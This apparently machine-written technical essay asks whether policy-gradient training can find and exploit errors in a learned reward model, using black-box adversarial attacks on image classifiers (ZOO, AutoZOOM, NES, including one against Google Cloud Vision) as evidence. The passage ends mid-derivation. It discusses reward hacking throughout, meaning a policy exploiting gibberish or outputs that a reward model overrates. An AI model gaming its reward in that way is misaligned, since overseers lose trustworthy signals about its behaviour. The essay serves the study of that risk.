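# Policy gradient as a black-box attack: what query attacks on image classifiers show about reinforcement learning against a learned reward

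## What a policy gradient learns from a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers of language models and image generators use it after first training the model on existing text or pictures. The scores often come from a reward model, a second neural network fitted to human judgements. Most developers turn scores into adjustments with policy gradient, a family of training rules that Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* as the predominant approach for language models.

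A deliberate search can find adversarial inputs, on which a learned network gives badly wrong answers, and there is no reason to think reward models lack them. The best-known search methods use the network's input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Policy gradient never computes that direction for the reward model and uses only one number per output. Some people conclude that reinforcement learning cannot find a reward model's adversarial inputs. Image classifiers offer a way to check this inference, because researchers have long attacked them using only queries, and one of their methods uses the policy gradient formula.

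### Classifiers, reward models and policies

An image classifier is a function that gives a picture a score for each label in a fixed set. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's many numerical weights to make its answers correct on a large collection of labelled pictures. It does not check the scores on pictures very different from those in the collection, or on pictures that someone has deliberately altered.

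In 2013, Szegedy and co-workers described how an attacker can make a deep network misclassify a picture by adding a perturbation, often too slight for a person to notice. A taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates such attacks by goal. A targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually train it on people's preferences between pairs of outputs, so that the preferred output gets the higher number. Shang and colleagues call this number a proxy reward, to distinguish it from the ground truth reward that supposedly governs the preferences. They call it reward hacking when maximising the proxy reward leads to poor results under the ground truth reward.

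An adversarial input to a reward model is an output that scores high but that the people who supplied its training data would have rated badly. High-scoring gibberish is the clearest example. An attacker on a classifier starts from a particular picture and must stay close to it, because closeness guarantees that the new label is wrong. An output that fools a reward model has no original to stay close to, so it can be any text or picture whose high score is undeserved.

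The policy is the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces output $y$ in response to input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given $x$ and the tokens before it. Sampling from the policy means drawing outputs at random with these probabilities.

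### What an attacker can read from the target

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute the input gradient exactly. The calculation is the one used to train networks, except that it finds how the score changes with the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The attacker moves the image slightly along this gradient, recomputes it, and repeats.

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's weights but can submit inputs, called queries, and read the replies, as any customer of a commercial image-recognition service can. In a score-based attack, the replies contain numbers, such as 0.83 for "cat" and 0.11 for "fox", so the attacker can see that a small change to the picture has moved the "cat" score from 0.83 to 0.82. Attackers with scores often use zeroth-order methods, which optimise a function using its values and not its derivatives. In a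 decision-based attack, the reply is only the label "cat", and almost every small change to the picture leaves the label unchanged. NIST describes deep networks as vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

Policy gradient has score-based access to the reward model. Each output the policy samples during training is a query, and the reward model returns one number. The developers normally have the reward model's weights and could compute its input gradient, but the training rule uses neither.

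### Deriving the update

The quantity to raise is the expected score. For a given prompt it is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where the sum runs over every possible output and weights each score by the output's probability. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The reward model has weights of its own, but they stay fixed while the policy trains, and the score of a given text is the same number whatever $\theta$ happens to be. So differentiation touches only one of the two factors:

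$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

As it stands this is correct and useless. Nobody can sum over all texts of a few hundred words, and, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, the expression is not an average over the policy's own outputs, so sampling from the policy cannot estimate it directly. The remedy is a fact about logarithms. Since $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, it follows that $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Put that into the sum and each term regains a factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is exactly what makes a sum an average:

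$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right].$$

Now sampling works. Draw a batch of outputs, score each one, multiply the score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and take the mean. The result is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta J$, and a step in its direction is the update. Shen and colleagues trace the method, known as REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Williams. Statisticians know the same formula as the score function estimator, the name that Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prefer. (That "score" is a technical term for the gradient of a log-probability and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.)

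The only derivative in the formula is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is taken with respect to the policy's weights and computed by working backwards through the policy network. The reward $r(x,y)$ enters as a plain number, and the reward model's input gradient, $\partial r/\partial y$, does not appear. The update would be identical if a clerk read each output and typed in the same scores by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the belief that the update uses the reward model's gradient as a common misunderstanding. It lists human-preference models, physical robots and non-differentiable checking rules as sources of reward that work with the same estimator.

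There is another estimator that does use the missing derivative. Suppose the output is a smooth function of the weights and some random noise, $y=g_\theta(z)$. Then one can differentiate straight through:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\partial g_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial r(x,y)}{\partial y}\right].$$

Schulman and colleagues call this the pathwise derivative. In attack terms, it is the white-box counterpart of policy gradient, because each sample gives a full input gradient, while REINFORCE gets only one number. Its estimates also tend to vary less from batch to batch. Image generators can use it, but it is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete, and differentiation requires small, continuous changes.

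REINFORCE's gradient estimates vary enough to cause problems in practice, so a constant baseline $b$ is usually subtracted from every score to reduce the variance. This doesn't change the expected update. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$, and multiplying it by $b$ still gives zero. When the baseline is the average score, the update makes better-than-average outputs more likely and worse-than-average outputs less likely.

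The two most widely used algorithms for language models, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), both build on the basic policy gradient, and neither uses a derivative of the reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that PPO commonly takes its baseline from another learned network that predicts the score, and that it clips the objective to discourage large changes to the policy in one update. GRPO does not use this extra network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training with either algorithm often includes a KL penalty for moving the policy away from its starting distribution, which doesn't use the reward model's derivative either.

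### Three outputs

A policy small enough to calculate by hand shows how the update treats a rare error. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible outputs, A, B and C. The policy stores an adjustable number, called a logit, for each output. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose also that C is gibberish that the reward model badly overrates.

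For a policy like this, the expected update to an output's logit simplifies to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-J)$, the output's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The average here is $J=0.90\times1+0.09\times2+0.01\times10=1.18$.

| Output | Probability | Score | Score minus average | Expected update to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | −0.18 | −0.162 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | +0.82 | +0.074 |
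| C | 0.01 | 10 | +8.82 | +0.088 |

The error, C, gets the largest upward push on this arithmetic, although the policy produces it only once in a hundred tries.

But these are expected updates, and a training run takes sampled ones. A batch of eight contains C with probability $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%. When C appears once, its logit rises by roughly 1.1, about twelve times the figure in the table. In the other 92% of batches, C's logit doesn't change if the baseline is the batch's mean score, because the scores measured from that mean sum to zero. The +0.088 is therefore an average over a few batches that raise C's logit a lot and many that leave it unchanged.

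The rarer an output is, the longer the policy usually takes to sample it. If the probability of output C is one in a hundred, thirty batches of eight samples would include it at least once about 91% of the time, even if the policy did not change. If the probability is one in a billion, a million samples would include it about 0.1% of the time. Until C is sampled, its score has no effect on training, whether it is ten or ten thousand.

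Even after C has appeared, GRPO limits the effect of a huge score. Suppose seven outputs in a group of eight score 1 and the eighth scores 10. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the eighth output an advantage of about 2.6. The advantage would still be about 2.6 if that output had scored 10,000. The effect of such an output therefore depends on how often it appears and whether it outscores the rest of the group.

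Rarity also affects which improvement the policy learns first. If we lower C's probability to 0.001 and add the difference to A's, the expected updates become −0.090, +0.081 and +0.009. B, a modest improvement that the policy already produces fairly often, now gets nine times the update that C does. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best-scoring output starts out rare enough, a mediocre but likelier one can hold the policy near it for an arbitrarily long time. In their simulations, the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. The policy first moved most of its probability to the mediocre output and stalled there, for longer the rarer the best output was at the start. When they cut the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy went directly to the best. They study rewards that slow useful training, but the same mechanics apply when the top-scoring output is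 an error of the reward model, so ordinary, decent outputs can slow the policy's move toward that error.

In the example, A, B and C have separate logits, so a push on B does not change C's. A language model uses the same weights for all texts, so making one text more likely also makes similar texts more likely. The general formula in Shang and colleagues accounts for this by writing the change in an output's logit as a sum over all outputs, each weighted by how closely its features resemble those of the output in question. An output that the policy has never sampled contributes nothing to the update, but it can still become probable because similar outputs scored well. A search that samples only common outputs can therefore move, in small steps, to outputs that the starting policy almost never produced.

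### Whether the search reaches the errors

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Gleave and McLean (2023) expect a policy trained on a learned reward model to exploit it. They divide alignment schemes into a main system and the helper systems used to train or check it, and ask whether the main system in each scheme has the ability and the incentive to exploit its helpers. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, they rate the ability as medium and both the incentive and the overall risk as high, though they note that the ratings are subjective. They rate the incentive as high because training maximises the helper's output, so exploiting the helper is "part of the training objective". They rate it as low for imitation learning, where the model only has to match a fixed set of demonstrations.

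They think the exploiting side doesn't need to be clever, and write that in practice the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process". Their main example is a 2022 attack on KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The adversary began with random weights and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version hardened against attack. They also observe that reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish even when developers retrained them during reinforcement learning, which is why developers use a KL penalty. Retraining can still correct the reward model if people notice the exploit and respond in time.

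This worry would remain even if human verdicts were perfect but too expensive to collect for every output. A reward model fitted to a sample of them would still have to extrapolate to outputs unlike any in the sample, and among a vast number of such outputs, some will score far too high. Similarly, when researchers optimise a picture to get the highest possible "dog" score from a classifier, the result is not a picture of a dog. New human verdicts can correct such errors once they are found. They help less if the policy can plan, because it might work out a high-scoring course of action without having tried it, and the first attempt could do the damage before new verdicts correct the error.

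All of that makes it likely that overrated outputs exist and that training would favour them once found, but it does not settle whether policy gradient finds them. Most of the simple attack algorithms in the classifier literature before 2023 needed gradients through the target, and policy gradient does not have gradients through the reward model. One objection is therefore that searching by sampled scores is too weak, because one noisy number per output gives little guidance in an enormous space, and the finely tuned inputs that gradient attacks find are unlikely to turn up by chance. Another is that the search is too confined, because the policy learns only from what it already produces. On this view, a model trained on human text or natural pictures mostly produces more of the same, and the KL penalty keeps it from moving far from that.

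Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model errs only on outputs to which the starting policy gives very little probability, a policy trained on its scores stays close, for a limited time, to one trained on the correct scores. This holds even with exact gradients, which include every output rather than a sample, because less probable outputs contribute less to the gradient. However, the condition is severe, because the starting probability that the theorem allows falls exponentially with the length of training. With feature vectors of length one, reward errors of at most 2, and a tolerated gap of 0.01 between the policies, the wrongly scored outputs must have a combined starting probability below about one in two million for one unit of the paper's training time, and below about one in fifty billion for two units. When this condition isn't met, the theorem doesn't establish whether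 the policies stay close or diverge. It also assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network. The theorem is good evidence that a short training run won't lead the policy to a very rare error, but only weak evidence about a long run.

As for weakness, the claim that policy gradient gets no information about the reward model's slope is true of each sample and can be false of the average. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, restate a known identity for outputs that vary continuously, such as pixel values. Let the policy produce a mean output $\bar y_\theta$ plus noise whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$. If the reward is differentiable and the noise density vanishes at its boundaries, then

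$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\left(\frac{\partial\bar y_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r(x,y)}{\partial y}\right].$$

The left side is the REINFORCE update, which uses only scores. The right side is the input gradient, averaged over the noise. Given enough samples, the scores are therefore sufficient to estimate a somewhat smoothed version of the direction a white-box attacker would compute. The difficulty is the number of samples required. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the score function estimator often grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled, and an image has many thousands.

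As written, the identity does not apply to text, because tokens are discrete and the reward has no gradient with respect to them. Asadulaev and colleagues extend their analysis to language models, but they recover only how credit flows between positions inside the policy, through its attention layers, and not the reward model's own gradient. Pixel values are continuous, so natural evolution strategies, a score-based attack on image classifiers, apply the identity to them directly.

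## Finite differences: estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

The most direct way to estimate an input gradient from scores is to change one pixel slightly, measure how the score changes, and repeat for every other pixel. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this method in *ZOO* (zeroth-order optimization), a score-based attack. It nearly matched a leading white-box attack on small images but needed millions of queries on large ones, which supports the objection that searching by scores is too weak.

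### The attack

ZOO adapts a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, one of the strongest of its time. Let $x_0$ be the original picture, $x$ the altered one and $t$ the wrong label the attacker wants. Both attacks minimise

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2+c\,f(x,t).$$

The first term keeps the altered picture close to the original, the second measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner compute $f$ from values inside the network. Chen and colleagues instead use the probabilities $F_i(x)$ that the classifier reports for each label $i$:

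$$f(x,t)=\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t}\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x),\;0\Big\}.$$

This loss is positive until $t$ becomes the most probable label, then zero. For an untargeted attack, the loss compares the original label with the most probable other label. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained classifier often puts nearly all its probability on one label. A rise in the probability of "grand piano" from 0.0006% to 0.006% is tiny in absolute terms, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 6% to 60%.

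The white-box attack computes its gradient exactly. ZOO estimates each component from two queries, using the symmetric difference formula

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at the $i$-th pixel value and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set $h$ to 0.0001. The error of the approximation shrinks with the square of $h$.

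Their largest target, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each. Estimating one full gradient over these 268,203 values takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. If the queries run one after another at 20 milliseconds each, a single step would take about three hours, and an attack can need hundreds of steps. An attacker with the weights needs very little computation by comparison. Nesterov (2011) points out in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that automatic differentiation gives all the partial derivatives with at most about four times the computation needed to evaluate the function once.

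### Avoiding the full gradient

ZOO uses coordinate descent instead of computing a full gradient. It picks a pixel value at random, estimates the slope for that value alone, adjusts the value, and moves on to another. Each adjustment takes two queries. To use a graphics processor efficiently, Chen and colleagues handle 128 values at a time, so one update takes 256 queries. They set the step sizes with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past slopes. The estimates don't have to be very accurate, since some white-box attacks succeed using only the sign of each slope.

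This was enough for small pictures. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues added three ways to reduce the computation. One was to optimise a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it by interpolation before adding it to the picture, which kept its full resolution. This shrank the search space to 3,072 values, for which a full gradient would take 6,144 queries.

A space that small may not contain a successful perturbation. The hierarchical version of the attack therefore starts at 32 × 32 and later enlarges the perturbation to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, keeping what it has found so far. The largest space has 49,152 values, too many to sample evenly, so ZOO also uses importance sampling. It divides the picture into regions and more often samples those where the perturbation has already grown large, which tend to lie around the main object.

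### Results against the white-box attack

Chen and colleagues ran ZOO and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured distortion as the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures.

| Pictures and goal | ZOO attempts | Success, white-box | Success, ZOO | Distortion, white-box | Distortion, ZOO |
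|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 200 | 100% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 900 | 100% | 98.9% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 100% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 900 | 100% | 96.8% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 150 | 100% | 88.9% | 0.37 | 1.20 |

The targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used 100 images from each dataset, with one attack for each of an image's nine wrong labels. On these small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack in success rate and distortion without access to the gradient, but it took longer, at about four minutes per targeted CIFAR-10 attack compared with ten seconds for the white-box attack.

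The gap was wider on ImageNet, but there Chen and colleagues kept ZOO to the 32 × 32 space and stopped each attack after 1,500 updates, or 384,000 queries. Estimating one full gradient at the original resolution would take more queries than that, yet the attacks changed the label of almost nine pictures in ten. The average distortion was three times the white-box figure, but equivalent to changing every colour value by only about 0.6 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

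The ZOO paper reports a targeted ImageNet attack on only one picture, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives no success rate. The picture was of a bagel, chosen from those on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target label was "grand piano", to which the classifier initially gave a probability of 0.0006%, compared with 97% for "bagel". With all three query-saving techniques, ZOO first succeeded at update 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. "Grand piano" was then the top label with a probability of just over 0.6%, so the classifier had very little confidence in its wrong answer. Without importance sampling, the first success came about 2,200 updates later, and without the hierarchical enlargement, the attack failed.

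Chen and colleagues report updates and running times, while average query counts come from a rerun of ZOO in *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018). The rerun made targeted attacks on 50 pictures each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a reduced search space throughout. ZOO needed an average of 13,325 to 35,738 queries for its first success on MNIST and 10,015 to 25,538 on CIFAR-10, depending on the initial weight given to the attack loss. On ImageNet it needed 2.23 million and succeeded on 76% of the pictures. Dimension can't fully explain that jump, because the ImageNet search space was 16 times as large as the CIFAR-10 one, while the query count at the same initial weight was more than 200 times as large. The ImageNet network was also different, and it had 1,000 labels instead of ten.

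### What dimension costs in theory

Perhaps ZOO is expensive only because it tests pixel values separately. An obvious alternative is to change all $d$ values at once in a random direction $u$ and see whether the loss goes up or down. Nesterov analyses this method in the 2011 working paper, which he and Spokoiny published as a journal article in 2017. Each step is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-h\,\frac{f(x_k+\mu u)-f(x_k)}{\mu}\,u,$$

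where $u$ is drawn from a normal distribution, $\mu$ is a small number and $h$ is now the step size. It takes two queries, however large $d$ is.

Suppose that $f$ is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, and that queries return exact values. With $h=1/(4(d+4)L)$, Nesterov proves that after $N$ steps the average excess over the minimum $f(x^*)$ is at most

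$$\frac{4(d+4)\,L\,\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{N+1},$$

plus a term that vanishes as $\mu$ shrinks. Ordinary gradient descent has a bound of the same form without the factor of $d$. The factor arises because the random estimate equals the gradient on average, but its squared length can average up to $d+4$ times the gradient's. Most of that length points in irrelevant directions, so the method has to take much shorter steps to stay stable.

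In this analysis, the number of queries therefore still grows with $d$ when the directions are random. Random directions need about $d$ times as many steps as finite differences, but only two queries per step instead of $2d$, so the totals are of the same order. When Nesterov tested the random method on a quadratic function known to be hard for gradient methods, it took about $4d$ times as many steps as gradient descent. He thinks the factor of four probably comes from his cautious step size.

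These guarantees are for particular methods, but *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves limits that apply to every method. The function to be minimised there is an average, $f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[F(\theta;X)]$, over a random quantity $X$. Each $F$ is convex, its gradients have bounded average squared size, and $\theta$ must stay within a bounded convex set. An algorithm that sees the full gradient for each sample of $X$ can get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. One that sees only two function values per sample needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor across the whole class.

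With one noisy value per sample, the number of samples needed rises to at least the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Two values for the same $X$ work much better because subtracting one from the other largely cancels the randomness they share. For a picture with 268,203 values, the algorithm needs about 270,000 times as many samples with pairs as it would with full gradients, and about 72 billion times as many with single values.

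Duchi and colleagues don't discuss reward models, and neither case matches policy gradient exactly. If $X$ is the prompt, REINFORCE with one output per prompt resembles the single-value case. GRPO, with its group baseline, uses differences between scores for the same prompt, much as the paired methods do.

A reward model's scores are also normally free of noise, so one might hope that the penalty disappears. It doesn't. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, consider algorithms that receive exact values, choose each query in the light of earlier answers, use randomness, and have unlimited computing power. Let $R$ be a known bound on the minimum's distance from the origin. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum of every smooth convex function with probability at least two thirds, where $\varepsilon$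 is at most $LR^2/32$, any such algorithm needs at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{5d}{16},\;\frac{d}{4096}\min\left\{d,\sqrt{\frac{LR^2}{\varepsilon}}\right\}\right\}$$

queries. For the full Inception-v3 picture, the first term alone is about 84,000. Quadratic functions, about the simplest curved functions there are, are already enough to force the bound.

### How far the theory supports the objection

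This is the best support for the view that searching by scores is too weak, because it doesn't depend on policy gradient being a crude algorithm. Even an ideal method that used only scores would need more queries as the dimension grows, while a white-box attacker would not. A training run that scored a million images of Inception-v3's input size would make enough queries for fewer than two full finite-difference gradients, and those queries would be spread over many prompts.

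But the assumptions limit what these lower bounds imply for neural networks. The bounds apply to the hardest functions in a class, and a particular classifier or reward model may be much easier. They also concern getting close to a minimum, while an attacker only has to change a label, and a policy only has to find an output that scores better than its usual ones.

Another gap is that a classifier's loss is not convex in the pixels. For smooth nonconvex functions, Nesterov proves that random search makes the average squared gradient as small as $\varepsilon^2$ in about $d/\varepsilon^2$ steps. But a small gradient only means that the loss is nearly flat at that input, which may not be adversarial. Randomness can also matter more without convexity. *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) describes a family of smooth nonconvex functions on which a randomised method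 needs far fewer function values than any deterministic one, although the guaranteed bound on that number still grows with $d$.

Experiments on classifiers had already shown that the worst case is a poor guide to how many queries an attack actually needs. In AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues replaced ZOO's pixel-by-pixel estimates with one random direction per step and kept the same coarse search space for ImageNet. The average number of queries to a first success fell from 2.23 million to 14,229, and the success rate rose from 76% to 100%. AutoZOOM's first successful images were more distorted than ZOO's, but it still needed over 99% fewer queries when both attacks were held to the same distortion limit. ZOO used 256 queries per update and AutoZOOM used two, which suggests that they made similar numbers of updates, roughly 8,700 and 7,100.

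A single random direction among 3,072 gives very little information about the gradient, yet thousands of such steps added up to a successful attack. The coarse space was essential, because when Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM on all of the roughly 270,000 values, it had not succeeded after 200,000 queries. Dimension therefore matters in practice, but attackers can search far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values by exploiting regularities in how classifiers respond. Evolution strategies also change every pixel at once, and they too need far fewer queries than ZOO.

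## Evolution strategies: the policy gradient formula applied to pixels

ZOO measures the slope at individual pixel values. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) instead adds random noise to every pixel value at once and estimates the slope from the scores of the noisy pictures. The method comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of algorithms that Wierstra and co-workers developed for optimising functions without derivatives. The central formula of NES is REINFORCE.

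### The estimator

Let $x$ be the current picture and $F(z)$ the probability that the classifier gives the target label on a picture $z$. NES raises the average of $F$ over noisy copies of $x$, and not $F(x)$ itself. Each copy is $z=x+\sigma u$, where every entry of $u$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise:

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\left[F(z)\right].$$

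Only the sampling probabilities depend on $x$, so the logarithm trick that produced REINFORCE works here too:

$$\nabla_x J(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[F(z)\,\nabla_x\log p(z\mid x)\right].$$

The log-density of a Gaussian is $-\|z-x\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(z-x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$. With $n$ samples, the estimate becomes

$$\nabla_x J(x)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i.$$

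The policy here is the Gaussian distribution. Its weights are the pixel values of $x$, its outputs are the noisy pictures, and its reward is $F$. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues had already used the estimator to train policies for video games and simulated robots, and they noted its similarity to REINFORCE.

For continuous outputs, the expected REINFORCE update is the smoothed input gradient multiplied by a matrix that describes how the policy's mean output depends on its weights. In this attack, the policy's weights are the pixel values of its mean output, so the matrix is the identity and the update equals the smoothed input gradient. The smoothing is slight because, with $\sigma=0.001$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise typically changes a colour value by a quarter of a brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale.

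### Pairs, signs and the limit on each pixel

The formula is too noisy to use as it stands. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.001, the target label has a probability of 0.3 at $x$, and adding $\sigma u$ raises it to 0.3002. The slope along $u$ is 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2, but the formula multiplies $u$ by 0.3002/0.001, or about 300. Almost all of that comes from the 0.3 that every noisy copy shares. This shared part averages out, but it would take over two million samples to match the accuracy of a single sample without it.

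Ilyas and colleagues therefore use antithetic sampling, which means that for every $x+\sigma u$ they also query $x-\sigma u$. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work, rewrite the estimate to show the effect:

$$\frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\frac{F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\left(\nabla F(x)\cdot u_i\right)u_i.$$

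If the opposite picture scores 0.2998, the multiplier is 0.0004/0.002 = 0.2, which is correct. Each pair is a finite difference like ZOO's, taken along a random direction instead of a single pixel value. Each score also serves as a baseline for the other, much as the group mean does in GRPO. Pairing also cancels the error from the curvature of $F$, which a baseline alone does not. Policy gradient on text can't use this kind of pairing, because a sampled sentence has no opposite.

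The attacker then takes a step that depends only on the sign of each entry in the estimate $\hat g$:

$$x_t=\Pi\left(x_{t-1}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g_t)\right).$$

Every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, $\eta=0.01$, and $\Pi$ then clips any value that has moved more than 0.05 (about 13 of 255 brightness levels) from the original picture. This is projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, with an estimate in place of the exact gradient. Ilyas and colleagues also use momentum, which blends each estimate with earlier ones. Taking signs, clipping and adding momentum change how the attacker uses the scores, but they add no information about the target.

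### Results on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues attacked a standard Inception-v3 network that labelled 78% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They drew test pictures at random, gave each a random target label, and used the same settings for every picture. They ran the attack with three levels of access.

| What the attacker sees | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
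| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier returned full probabilities, the attack could use up to a million queries per picture. Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, charged about $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so an attack using the median number of queries would have cost about $28. The 2017 version reports the same success rate and a mean of 24,780 queries, more than double the median, so a minority of pictures needed far more queries than the rest. On CIFAR-10, the mean was 4,910 queries and the success rate was 99.6%.

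On ImageNet, the NES attack needed on average about a ninetieth of the queries ZOO needed in Tu and colleagues' rerun, although the two experiments limited the perturbation differently. More surprisingly, the NES attack searched all 268,203 colour values, while AutoZOOM had failed at full resolution after 200,000 queries. Using more directions per step and allowing a generous change to each value probably both helped, but nobody varied them separately in these experiments.

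When the attacker sees only the top label and its probability, the original picture gives no information about the target label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture that already has the target label. They pull it towards the original by shrinking the allowed difference from 0.5 to 0.05, taking NES steps to keep the target label on top. If a step would lose the label, they try a smaller one. If that fails too, they increase the allowed difference and shrink it more slowly.

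The label-only attack works the same way but must compute its own score. It adds small random noise to the current picture 50 times and measures how often the classifier still returns the target label. This happens more often for a picture well inside the target label's region than for one near the edge, so the share can stand in for the missing probability. Each gradient estimate needs 50 such scores, and each score needs 50 queries, so the median number of queries was about 54 times that of the attack with access to the top label's probability.

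A policy trained on pass-or-fail rewards also receives coarse feedback, but unlike the label-only attack, it cannot normally start from an adversarial output and work backwards. It starts from its ordinary outputs, and if they all fail, their scores are equal and the update is zero. The label-only result is therefore weaker evidence about policy gradient than the full-probability result, where the attacker started from the original picture and followed small changes in probability.

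Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels, from a set Google had not published in full, with confidence scores that did not behave like probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%, though it still listed snow and ice among the other labels. This attack could change each colour value by up to 0.1, twice the limit used on Inception-v3. The 2017 version of the paper also describes an untargeted attack on a picture of a rifle, which lowered the highest score of any label related to guns. These demonstrations show that a commercial system of that period was vulnerable, but they give no success rate because each attack used only one picture.

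### How poor the estimate is

The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $d$ the number of colour values and $m$ the number of random directions. For one direction $u$, the estimate is $(g\cdot u)u$, which equals $g$ on average. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the variance of this estimate as $(d-1)\|g\|^2$ for directions of fixed length, and normally distributed directions give nearly the same value.

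Averaging over $m$ independent directions divides the variance by $m$. The estimate's typical length is then $\|g\|\sqrt{1+(d-1)/m}$, but the part of it that lies along $g$ still averages only $\|g\|$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d}}.$$

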